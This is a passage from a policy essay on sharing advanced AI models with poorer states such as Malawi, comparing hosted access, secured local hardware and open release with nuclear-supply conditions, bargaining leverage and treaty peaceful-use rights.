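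Most of these checks depend on the weights being secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring has to cover every running copy of a model, so it suggests keeping the weights in a few well-protected places. If someone misuses a stolen copy elsewhere, the ministry's logs can miss it even if the ministry keeps them honestly.

A ministry that loses its model whenever it reports a dangerous answer will soon stop reporting, so the agreement should penalize concealing a fault much more heavily than the fault itself. And if one nurse sells her password, the supplier should close her account without penalizing the other clinics.

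### Conditions on nuclear supply

Nuclear suppliers have attached conditions like these for decades. Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), forbids every party to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under international safeguards, meaning accounting rules and inspections. The article also covers equipment specially designed to process, use or produce the material. Because the rule binds all suppliers in the treaty, a buyer can't easily avoid safeguards by changing supplier. An AI agreement would need at least the United States and China to accept a common rule. Otherwise, a ministry that disliked American conditions could ask a Chinese company for a better offer.

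The United States adds its own conditions. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a country's government before American companies can export reactors or fuel to that country. Title 42 of the U.S. Code sets nine requirements for agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. The right-hand column lists a possible rough equivalent of each for AI.

| Requirement in a US nuclear agreement | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
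|---|---|
| Safeguards for as long as the buyer has the material, even if the agreement ends | Monitoring for as long as the ministry has the weights |
| International safeguards on all the country's peaceful nuclear work | Inspection of all its large AI servers, whoever supplied them |
| No explosive or other military use | No use for weapons or cyberattacks |
| A US right to demand the material back after a nuclear test or the end of safeguards | Deletion of the weights |
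| No transfer to others without US consent | The same for weights |
| Adequate physical security | Guarded and sealed servers |
| US approval before enriching or reprocessing the material | Approval before fine-tuning |
| US approval of storage sites for plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Approval of the data centre |
| The same rules for anything made with sensitive technology from the US | The same rules for new models trained on this model's answers |

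Some of these conditions would be burdensome. If the enrichment rule were applied to fine-tuning, the ministry would need a foreign government's permission every time it trained the model on new clinic notes in Chichewa.

According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), the United States must stop nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons if the president finds that the state has tested a nuclear device, ended or materially violated its international safeguards, or materially violated its agreement with the United States. The president can waive the cut-off on security grounds unless Congress passes a resolution against the waiver. Each export also needs its own licence or other authorisation, so officials have repeated chances to reconsider.

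This precedent fits hosted access fairly well, because the ministry would go on needing its supplier, much as a reactor's owner needs fresh fuel.

The precedent fits badly once the ministry holds weights it can copy. An inspector who finds all the uranium listed in a country's records has good evidence that nobody has taken any, but finding an intact 167-gigabyte file on the ministry's server doesn't show whether someone has copied it. A right to demand the weights back is equally weak, because the ministry could delete the file in front of witnesses and keep another copy. Gomes writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and concludes that governments should regulate the hardware, which inspectors can find and count.

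Ordinary reactor fuel needs more enrichment or reprocessing before anyone could make a bomb from it, so inspectors can watch for that step. A strong AI model, by contrast, might help both a nurse and a hacker without any modification.

### The health ministry's three options

With hosted access, the supplier checks the nurse's account, filters her question and records the exchange. It can close one account or the whole service within minutes. The ministry never holds the weights, so it can't lose them or pass them on.

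With secured local hardware, the server is in Lilongwe, but the ministry can't read or copy the weights. It might work like this:

1. The supplier delivers the weights in encrypted form.
2. When the server starts, its chip sends a signed statement of which software it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. If the supplier has approved that software, it sends a key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
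4. Nurses' questions and the model's answers pass through a single interface that gives no access to the weights.
5. The key expires after 30 days, and the supplier renews it if the ministry has kept to the agreement.

The US government once planned to require part of this. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the later-cancelled export rule would have made some foreign data centres keep controlled weights behind a "narrow, well-defined API", so that even employees with physical access couldn't steal them.

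*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) illustrates what strong protection involves. It keeps the weights in an isolated part of the network, inside one building, where only authorised software can run. It also limits how much data can leave, which is effective because answers are tiny compared with weights. If the ministry's service sends 12,000 answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, it needs only 24 megabytes a day. With the limit set there, a thief who used all of it every day would need 19 years to smuggle out a 167-gigabyte model.

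A poor ministry could not simply buy such a system today. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated encryption and key-control methods on models as large as the leading ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects secure hardware to make it much harder to steal a model and strip out its safeguards, but doesn't consider it a complete solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that protection against the most capable states could take many years. A supplier would therefore be taking a real risk if it sent its strongest model to Lilongwe soon.

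With an open release, the ministry downloads the weights and owes the developer only what the licence requires.

| Condition | Hosted access | Secured local hardware | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on purpose | Yes, with filters and records | Yes, with filters and records | Only as a licence term |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes, by the supplier | Yes, on the server itself | No |
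| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| Security for the weights | The supplier provides it | Yes, if the hardware works | No |
| No onward transfer | Yes, though users can share accounts | Yes, if the hardware works | No |
| Inspection | Yes, mainly of accounts | Yes, including the server room | No |
| Updates | The supplier installs them | The supplier can require them | Voluntary |
| Suspension | Within minutes | When the key expires | No |

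Secured hardware protects the ministry's privacy more than its independence, because patient records can stay in Malawi but the supplier can still turn off the model by refusing to renew the key.

A supplier state can also attach conditions to the help it offers with an open model. It might pay for servers and engineers if the recipient country's ministry screens its users and reports incidents. A ministry that broke its promise would lose this support but keep the model, so the penalty would matter most to countries that can't run the model alone. The penalty would have no effect on fraudsters who had downloaded the same weights.

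### Precautions before an open release

Almost everything a developer can do to make an open model safer has to happen before publication. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. Under their framework, developers can publish green models in full, but should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones and suspend the release of red ones. A model that is acceptable as a hosted service may be too dangerous to publish, because the developer gives up control over its use and people can remove its safeguards. Developers following the framework should therefore judge a model by the most harmful version that a well-resourced user could make from it.

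OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that the company delayed the release, adapted the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. A supplier state could require its own companies to run such tests, which would protect people in Malawi even though their government had signed no agreement.

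The most durable precaution may be to remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without such material were much harder to turn to harmful uses than models given safeguards after training. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. For example, a developer could leave out detailed work on making viruses more dangerous and still produce a model that summarises patient records well.

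Even if developers filter the training data, a user can give the model the missing information, perhaps through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which material leads to which abilities, and an overly broad filter might remove knowledge about infectious diseases that a nurse needs. Filtering out hacking skills is probably even harder, since finding a flaw in a program is also the first step in fixing it.

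Documentation helps the ministry more directly. If the developer publishes the test results, the known faults and the languages it tested, the ministry can see that nobody has checked the model in Chichewa and pay for that testing itself. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the data, training method or model, so developers should document which version each result applies to.

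Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, but they are the weakest of these precautions. They are hard to enforce, and Tse and colleagues note that people who adapt a model and upload the new version often leave out the restrictions. Sites such as Hugging Face could check the identity of people who download risky models. This would make the models somewhat harder to get, but it would not cover copies that people pass on privately.

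### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, is the most serious attempt to combine sharing with safety. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework's three parts are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what Global Majority states need in place before they can benefit.

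The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) summarises a workshop held for the project in September 2025. It proposes open licences with safeguards, controlled settings in which countries can try out new uses, and protection for traditional knowledge and cultural assets. Shared public AI infrastructure would have standards for safety, consent and inclusion from the start. It also proposes a review, led by Global Majority countries, of AI's effects after deployment, including harms such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work.

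These safeguards mostly protect people in the recipient country, while the nuclear ban on onward transfer mainly protects the supplier and third countries. The review could be especially useful to the ministry because local doctors would help decide which harms count. But a review can identify harm only after it happens, and an open licence with safeguards is still hard to enforce.

Workshop participants also wanted governments to commit to open-weight models at India's AI summit in February 2026. Such a commitment could conflict with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, though the summary prioritises "resource-efficient baseline models", which are less likely to be dangerous. For proprietary models, it suggests an approach based on the patent pools and differentiated licences that widened access to medicines. A company might license its model cheaply to Malawi's ministry and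 charge a Swiss hospital the full price.

### What the conditions would cost the ministry

Monitoring for misuse would expose patients' private messages. Suppose the service handles 12,000 questions a day, one in every 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse, and the filter catches every attempt but also flags 0.5% of innocent questions. It would flag about 60 innocent questions a day and one real attempt about every eight days, or 500 innocent questions for each real attempt. If the supplier's staff reviewed every flagged question, foreigners would regularly read about Malawians' pregnancies and infections. Local staff could review the questions first and forward only those that looked like misuse, but the supplier would have to trust them.

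Negotiations also take time. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the US Congress has 90 days of session to review a nuclear agreement, and that the agreement permits exports but doesn't guarantee them. AI models become outdated much faster than reactors. If open models trail closed ones by six months and the negotiations take a year, an open model may match the promised one before it is delivered. The ministry should therefore ask for access to each new version instead of a particular model.

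The ministry would also give up some control over a public service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers who lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. A foreign government that can suspend clinical advice could threaten to suspend it to press Malawi on unrelated policies. Dennis and colleagues warn about this kind of coercion.

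The history of nuclear cooperation suggests this worry is reasonable. The United States approved a nuclear agreement with China in 1985, but Congress blocked export licences until the president had certified that China would use the exports peacefully and had reported on its non-proliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress also suspended cooperation, and the agreement did not take practical effect until March 1998. Human rights abuses may be a good reason to withhold technology, but they are not a matter of nuclear safety. A health ministry could likewise lose its model over a dispute unrelated to how its nurses used it.

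The United States has also set very different terms for different buyers. India never joined the NPT, yet Congress exempted it from some of the usual requirements in 2006. Two years later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, made an exception for India at Washington's request, according to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation Nonproliferation Reforms or Devil You Know*. The United Arab Emirates had to accept more intrusive inspections before it could receive American nuclear exports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complains that the agreement the Trump administration recently sent to Congress for Saudi Arabia doesn't require such inspections. Malawi has far less to offer the United States than any of these three countries, so it could easily end up with the strictest terms, which might deter it from joining at all.

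A good agreement would limit the supplier as well as the ministry. Article III.3 of the NPT requires safeguards to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. An AI agreement could include a similar clause and list the only grounds for suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, and *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees". The guarantee would have to come from the supplier's government, because a contract with a company would not protect the ministry if that government restricted exports.

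Malawi would still struggle to enforce a promise against the United States, so it should ask for something it can use without winning a legal case. For example, a third party could hold a deposit that pays for a substitute during any suspension. At the earlier price of $3 an hour for each accelerator, renting four costs $288 a day. A $50,000 deposit would keep the ministry's reserve open model running for nearly six months, though the nurses might get worse advice from it.

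## Does open release take away the reason to join an agreement?

The open model that Malawi's health ministry holds in reserve would keep its clinics going during a suspension. Having that model would also make it easier for Malawi to refuse the supplier's agreement, or to break it later. Critics of open release think this could ruin an AI bargain.

### The heaviest duties a state would accept

Let F be the value to a state of the model access a supplier offers, A the value of other assistance, such as money and engineers, and O the value of its outside option, meaning what it could get without joining. The state gains by joining only if the duties cost it less than the extra benefits are worth, so:

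**heaviest acceptable duties = F + A − O**

Suppose F is 100 and A is 10. While the best free model is poor, O is 20 and the state will accept duties with a total burden of up to 90. A developer then publishes a strong model, which raises O to 90 and lowers that limit to 20. If screening users is a burden of 15 and letting in inspectors is a burden of 40, the supplier could have obtained both duties before the release but can obtain only screening afterwards.

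But a state without servers can't get the full 90 from a free model. If it gets only 30% of that value, its outside option is worth 27 and the limit goes back up to 83.

| Situation | F | A | Outside option the state can realise | Heaviest acceptable duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak open model | 100 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Strong open model, enough computing power | 100 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Strong open model, little computing power | 100 | 10 | 27 | 83 |

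These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real state. They are also based on the assumption that developers outside the agreement will keep publishing strong models.

In the example, the shortage of computing power restores 63 of the 70 points of leverage that the release took away, but it may restore them to a different party. The state now has a model but needs computing power to run it, so whoever controls chips and data centres has the leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. Either country could make the state a good offer or undermine the other's offer.

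A supplier that wants to keep its leverage also has a reason not to give servers away. Once the ministry owns them, it can run the free model properly, so O rises to 90 and the limit on any further duties falls to 10 (100 − 90, with the assistance already delivered). Renting them out instead would preserve the supplier's leverage but deny the ministry the independence that made open weights attractive to it.

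The leverage a release removes depends on what the state wants the model for. ORF Middle East, a research organisation, claims that Chinese open models are now good enough for most business uses at a fraction of the price of American ones. If that is also true of summarising patient records, O is close to F for the health ministry. O is probably much lower than F for an agency defending hospital networks against attackers who use the newest closed models. Malawi would also need little inducement to accept some duties, such as screening users and reporting dangerous answers, because these would protect its own patients.

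### Joining and staying

A supplier can offer access to persuade a state to join an agreement, or threaten to withdraw access if the state breaks the rules. An open release can weaken that threat even after the state has joined.

Suppose the state joins while O is 20 and accepts duties that lower its payoff by 60. It gets 50 from the agreement (100 + 10 − 60), which is better than 20. A year later, a strong open model raises O to 90. The terms haven't changed, but the state would now gain 40 by leaving, so the supplier's threat to cut it off no longer deters it from leaving.

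The threat can also become stronger over time. If the ministry has trained its nurses on the supplier's model and spent a year testing it in Chichewa, switching to another model might cost it 50. Leaving would then be worth only 40, so the ministry would stay. Keeping a tested reserve model prepares the ministry for a suspension, but it also makes the ministry harder to punish because it lowers the cost of switching.

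*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI's benefits in negotiations, favours API access over weights because suppliers can cut off API access but can't take back weights they have delivered. It also suggests that both sides move in small, reversible steps, or put in escrow something valuable that they lose if they break the agreement.

Punishment also has to come soon enough to matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down, each knowing the other may start racing again if it discovers cheating. A company that cheats gains a lasting lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the time before anyone notices and g is the agreed speed as a fraction of full speed. If both agreed to go at half speed and detection takes six months, the cheater gets three months ahead. An outside evaluator working inside the company who noticed within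 a month would cut the lead to about two weeks. The model is about companies, but states making a similar promise would face the same problem. The punishment in the model is the other side's return to racing, and publishing weights doesn't remove that threat.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain between two states competing to develop a powerful and risky technology. The laggard gives up developing that technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The paper finds that when the rewards for being first are high, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

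In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Research brings in enough money along the way to cover its expenses, so the laggard will race even with a poor chance of winning. The leader can share technology worth 25 to the laggard, but would give up an advantage worth 15 by doing so.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's value: race or deal | Leader's value: race or deal | Result |
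|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 45 or 25 | 55 or 85 | The laggard refuses and they race |
| Medium | 20% | 20 or 25 | 80 or 85 | Both accept the deal |
| Large | 5% | 5 or 25 | 95 or 85 | The leader refuses and they race |

A laggard close behind won't give up a 45% chance of winning for technology worth 25. One that is far behind would take the technology, but the leader won't give up 15 to remove a 5% risk. The example leaves out accidents, which in Stafford and Trager's model can hurt both sides and so give both another reason to avoid a race. In Yotov's (2025) model, where states arm themselves because international institutions protect them poorly, leaders are also more likely to block technology transfers to countries that are further behind.

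The leader can't simply pay the laggard to stay out, because a laggard that stops its research falls further behind. Eventually it can't threaten to race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring by both sides.

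If American companies publish technology that the United States might have offered China, China gets it without giving anything up, and the United States can't withhold it later as a punishment. Publication may also change the size of the American lead. This could help if the lead was so large that the United States saw no need for a deal, but it could prevent a deal if the lead was already the right size for one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months and warns that each side's incentives may depend sensitively on the lead. Nobody knows whether seven months is small, medium or large in this context.

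A seven-month lead also doesn't mean the leader could safely stop for seven months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In its model, the follower does its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by picking up the leader's advances. If that fraction were 10%, a leader that stopped would lose 47% of its advantage in six months (1 − 0.9^6), before counting the follower's own research. Published weights would presumably raise the fraction, so a leader that expected to pause would have a reason to publish less beforehand.

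Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, and China trails the United States in AI. Their releases don't give China anything it lacked, so they hardly reduce what the United States could offer it, but they greatly reduce what either country could offer one without comparable models, such as Malawi.

### What a bargain would ask of other states

Malawi can't threaten to win an AI race, so nobody needs to offer it benefits to stay out of one. Negotiators would want other things from it.

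*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would mostly regulate models trained with more than a certain number of calculations. Developers of these models would have to pass safety tests and meet standards for security and management. Wide participation matters because the supply chain for AI hardware and the harm AI can do both cross many borders. A state that builds no leading models could still inspect large data centres on its territory, stop people smuggling chips through its ports and prosecute hackers who attack other countries.

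The burden of such duties depends heavily on the threshold, and the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes 10^25 calculations, which would place almost no burden on Malawi. Miotti and Wasil propose 10^21, which could affect the adaptation of open models to local languages. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use. The larger SEA-LION model uses 12 billion parameters at a time and had 33.5 billion tokens of continued training, which comes to about 2.4 × 10^21 calculations, above the lower limit. Uganda's Sunflower would stay below that limit, at no more than about 2 × 10^20 even if its chips had run at full speed. Proposals differ on whether further training should count at all, and a recipient would benefit from settling that point before signing.

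Restraint by states with the money and electricity for very large data centres matters more, because developers could avoid the rules by training models there. The best example is the United Arab Emirates, which, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, has its own open-weight Falcon models but needs American chips. To get an agreement on a five-gigawatt AI campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This suggests that a state with open models will still accept conditions in exchange for computing power, though it is only one case and the conditions served American strategy more than safety.

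Some richer states may also be able to build competitive models together. A memo described by Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data to do so. If they succeeded, they would depend less on a supplier's offer, and other states would have more reason to want them to exercise restraint.

Under the formula, suppliers therefore have the most leverage over the states whose cooperation they need least. As with Commey's attackers and defenders, withholding a model puts pressure only on those who can't get a substitute. A rich state that realises 90% of the open model's value would accept duties with a burden of up to 29, while a state that realises 30% would accept up to 83. Yet the rich state is the one that could host a dangerous training run. This seriously weakens the case for withholding models as a bargaining tool,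 although poor states' cooperation against smuggling and cybercrime also has some value.

Access may also matter less to states than F suggests. A Ukrainian contributor to a report from the Tony Blair Institute explains that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". A state that holds this view will value hosted access less than the hosted model's test scores would imply. The nuclear precedent is also mixed, because access to civilian technology was only part of what Ukraine received when it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. It got fuel for its reactors and security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Researchers could learn what moves states in an AI bargain by studying the demands states make in actual negotiations, particularly the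 ones they refuse to drop.

### What suppliers could still offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall* sorts the possible offers into money and other resources, access to advanced AI, help with national security, and a voice in decisions. Openly releasing a strong model would affect these very differently.

| Offer | Probable effect of a strong open release on its value |
|---|---|
| The supplier's newest model | Lower, especially for routine work |
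| A model one to three generations old | Much lower, perhaps nothing |
| Servers and chips | Higher, because there is a free model to run on them |
| Engineers and training | Higher, for the same reason |
| Money | Little change |
| Protection against attack | Little change, or higher if attackers use the open model |
| A voice in how developers test and release models | Little change |

The essay suggests that the United States could limit the risks of sharing by offering models one to three generations behind its best. But open models are only four to six months behind the best, so a ministry could probably download something just as good. The idea would work only if American companies kept their best models private for so long that even the older ones were better than anything on the market, which the essay raises as a possibility.

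It also separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing, meaning arrangements that change the balance of power between the two states. Cheap model access might persuade a government to regulate its own companies. A government asked to give up its own advanced AI programme would probably want power, such as a say over the supplier's most advanced models. Open release is hardly relevant to that negotiation, because it gives nobody a say over the supplier's next model.

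*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways members of an American-led partnership might get access to a shared model. People in member countries could use it through an API, or the partnership could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each country. The paper also notes that in many international agreements, poorer countries supply something in return, such as genetic resources. In an AI agreement, they might supply minerals or cheap electricity.

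Plans for American AI exports already include chips and finance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* recommends that Washington use diplomacy and export finance to win over treaty allies and important undecided states in the Global South. This would be a trade policy, but the government could attach safety conditions to the finance.

Open models might weaken this kind of leverage too. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that American officials worry that Chinese open models will complicate their attempt to keep a lead through export controls. But a free model also creates demand for the chips that run it, which could strengthen the leverage instead. Researchers could test this by comparing the conditions that states accepted for chips before and after a major release such as Kimi K3, and by checking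 whether the states with the fewest servers accepted the most conditions.

### Leverage and coercion

The formula measures how much a supplier could demand, not how much it should. A state that would accept a burden of 83 in safety duties might equally accept the same burden in pressure over its votes at the United Nations. Woodward and Rogoyski expect suppliers to ask for security commitments, limits on Chinese technology and favourable treatment when governments buy equipment. Dennis and colleagues add that a supplier might require a country to use only its own cloud service or forbid it to develop competing models. They also point out that a country that has planned around promised benefits can be more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdraws them.

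Open release reduces a supplier's leverage over states that might join an agreement, which can be an advantage. If a state has a good alternative, the supplier can't impose very burdensome terms and has to offer ones the state finds worthwhile. But the state may then also refuse duties that protect other countries, such as inspections and limits on large training runs, because it finds them too burdensome.

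Coercion can also destroy the leverage it relies on. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same with AI: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Open weights make exit possible even for poor states such as Malawi, which could never have built its own navigation satellites but can download a model.

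The Fable 5 order doesn't settle how serious the danger is, because the American government gave a security reason for it. A pattern of suppliers suspending access over trade, votes or other disputes unrelated to safety would be stronger evidence for the coercion objection. The objection would look much weaker if suppliers instead suspended access after actual safety breaches and restored it when the state corrected them.

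### Generosity and trust

Defenders of open release sometimes argue that generosity will achieve more than bargaining, because states that have received help without conditions will be more willing to cooperate on safety. China's new AI organisation comes closest to a test of this. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), written before the founding ceremony, contrasts its open membership with clubs that admit states on the basis of shared values. China expected many governments to prefer an organisation that required very little of them. WAICO now has 38 founding members, which suggests that China was right. But a state's willingness to join an organisation with few duties doesn't show that it would accept more later, and membership in WAICO may even give it a better alternative to joining a stricter agreement.

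Dennis and colleagues give an example of useful sharing without much trust. The United States gives other governments, including China, data on satellite positions because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. A supplier has the same reason to give away tools for detecting AI-enabled attacks, whatever the recipient promises. This supports giving away things that reduce shared risks, but not publishing every model.

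Trust may matter mainly because it makes a supplier's promises worth more. Suppose the state with few servers, after COVAX, expects to receive only half of what the supplier promises. The offer is then worth 55 instead of 110, and the heaviest duties the state will accept fall from 83 to 28. Distrust removes almost as much of the supplier's leverage as a strong open model would in a state with plenty of servers. Suppliers that want an agreement could therefore gain a lot by keeping small promises on time, even if they cannot control other countries' releases. To find out whether unconditional gifts also help, researchers would have to compare similar states that received aid with and without conditions, and see which later reported more incidents and admitted more inspectors.

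### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Most proposals for an AI bargain borrow from the nuclear treaty. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons why the comparison fails:

- AI has far more uses. Less than 10% of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, while AI could be useful in almost every industry, so restricting it costs much more.
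- Suppliers can control plutonium and enriched uranium because few countries have them. AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, and other makers may catch up.
- Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. They also think states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

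The second reason is the most damaging to an AI bargain, and the growth of open models since June 2025 has strengthened it. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, similarly concludes that states other than the United States and China can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building leading models. But it also finds near-monopolies at every level of the industry and expects these states to remain dependent in one way or another. Horowitz and Kahn may therefore be too quick to dismiss chips as a reason to join. Some chips are smuggled, but that doesn't make them easy to get, and a ministry in Lilongwe can't obtain a whole data centre that way.

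Some would prefer an AI agreement that builds on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Countries follow its rules without being given aircraft in return, largely because their airlines want to land abroad. Such an agreement could work similarly if members only bought AI services from countries that met the standard. Open release wouldn't weaken that incentive, but the incentive would be weak for a state like Malawi that sells few such services.

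*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars actively dispute whether the nuclear system has done more harm than good, with critics blaming the policy of sharing civilian technology. The system is therefore not a proven model for AI governance to copy.

The third reason could stop being true. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might give whoever built it a lasting advantage, though they consider this unproven. If it did, a free model six months behind would be a poor substitute for the best one, and F would again be far above O. It would support their view if states with slightly older models kept up in trade, science and defence. If such states start to fall behind quickly, access to the newest model will be worth a great deal in a negotiation, provided the supplier is still willing to share it.

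## Can a unilateral release fulfil a duty to share peaceful technology?

A supplier state that is willing to share its best AI model this year may be unwilling next year. Malawi might therefore ask for a peaceful-use right, which is a treaty right to use a dangerous technology for civilian purposes, and for a duty on suppliers to help. The supplier could reply that it has already fulfilled this duty because its companies published their models before the treaty was signed. States have argued about similar duties for more than fifty years, and those arguments give some idea of whether other states would accept this reply.

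### The treaty language

Article IV of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination", provided they keep their promises about weapons. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must also contribute to civilian nuclear energy elsewhere, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

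Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, repeats most of the second paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, applying it to biological agents and toxins. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is firmer about trade but has no sentence requiring states to help if they can.

| | Nuclear, Article IV | Biological, Article X | Chemical, Article XI | Possible AI version |
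|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to use | To research, produce and use nuclear energy | To take part in exchange for peaceful purposes | To develop, make, acquire, transfer and use chemicals | The ministry may run and adapt models for civilian purposes |
| Duty not to obstruct | Facilitate exchange | Facilitate exchange and avoid hampering development | Facilitate exchange and keep no trade restrictions incompatible with the convention | No supplier state blocks models or servers without a safety reason |
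| Duty to assist | States that can help must contribute | States that can help must contribute | No general duty to contribute | States that can help provide servers, training or money |

A supplier state can meet its duty not to obstruct access to technology while neglecting its duty to help other states obtain it. For example, the United States could let Malawi buy a server without helping to pay for it.

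### What states think they owe

Christopher Ford, then a senior US State Department official, gave the supplier's reading of the nuclear treaty at its 2005 review conference. In *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005), he argued that the words "fullest possible" allow for limits on cooperation. In his view, no party has to help any particular state or hand over any particular technology, and a supplier should refuse if it thinks its help would spread weapons. He also thought that states that broke the weapons rules lost their claim to the benefits. This reading allowed for President Bush's proposal to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had full-scale plants, while offering the others reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

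Many developing countries read the same paragraph as an obligation to share technology with them. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at this year's review conference, called for "the fulfilment of the obligations" on exports and urged the conference to reject any restrictions on peaceful exchange. The group claims a right to the full fuel cycle, including enrichment. It also wants help training skilled workers and predictable money for aid projects that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't currently fund.

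Nearly everyone endorses the right to use nuclear energy. The *EU statement* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) reaffirmed it at the same conference. Suppliers are more careful about the duty to assist. The United Kingdom's *National Statement for Main Committee 3* (2026) describes wider access to civilian nuclear technology as Britain's "goal", a weaker commitment than the Non-Aligned Movement demands.

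Before the 2026 NPT Review Conference, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear* (Pandey, 2026) asked whether it would settle the dispute over peaceful nuclear uses under Article IV. The conference ended in May without an agreed document, as had the previous two (*UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, Geo News, 2026). The peaceful-use dispute may not have been the cause, since *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. But in November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still counted peaceful uses among the unresolved disagreements.

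States in the biological and chemical weapons treaties have had a similar dispute over the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states that coordinate their controls on materials and equipment useful for making such weapons. Some developing countries say these controls break the treaties' promise of free exchange. Members answer that the controls prevent violations of the same treaties and block few sales.

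The nuclear treaty uses words of obligation, "undertake" and "shall", so a rich supplier would find it hard to defend refusing all help. But the treaty names no amount, technology or recipient, so it is very difficult to prove that a particular refusal is a breach.

Recipients have probably gained more from competition between suppliers than from Article IV. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, report that only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan renounced enrichment and reprocessing in their agreements with the United States. Russia and China offer more generous loans, so the United States finds it hard to demand more of recipients than those two suppliers do.

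### The case for fulfilment in advance

Cheung and Wang come close to this claim when they write that, with China's open models, "the benefits have already been handed over". They were comparing the models with slow development loans, not making a legal argument, but a supplier's lawyer could base such an argument on the nuclear treaty's wording.

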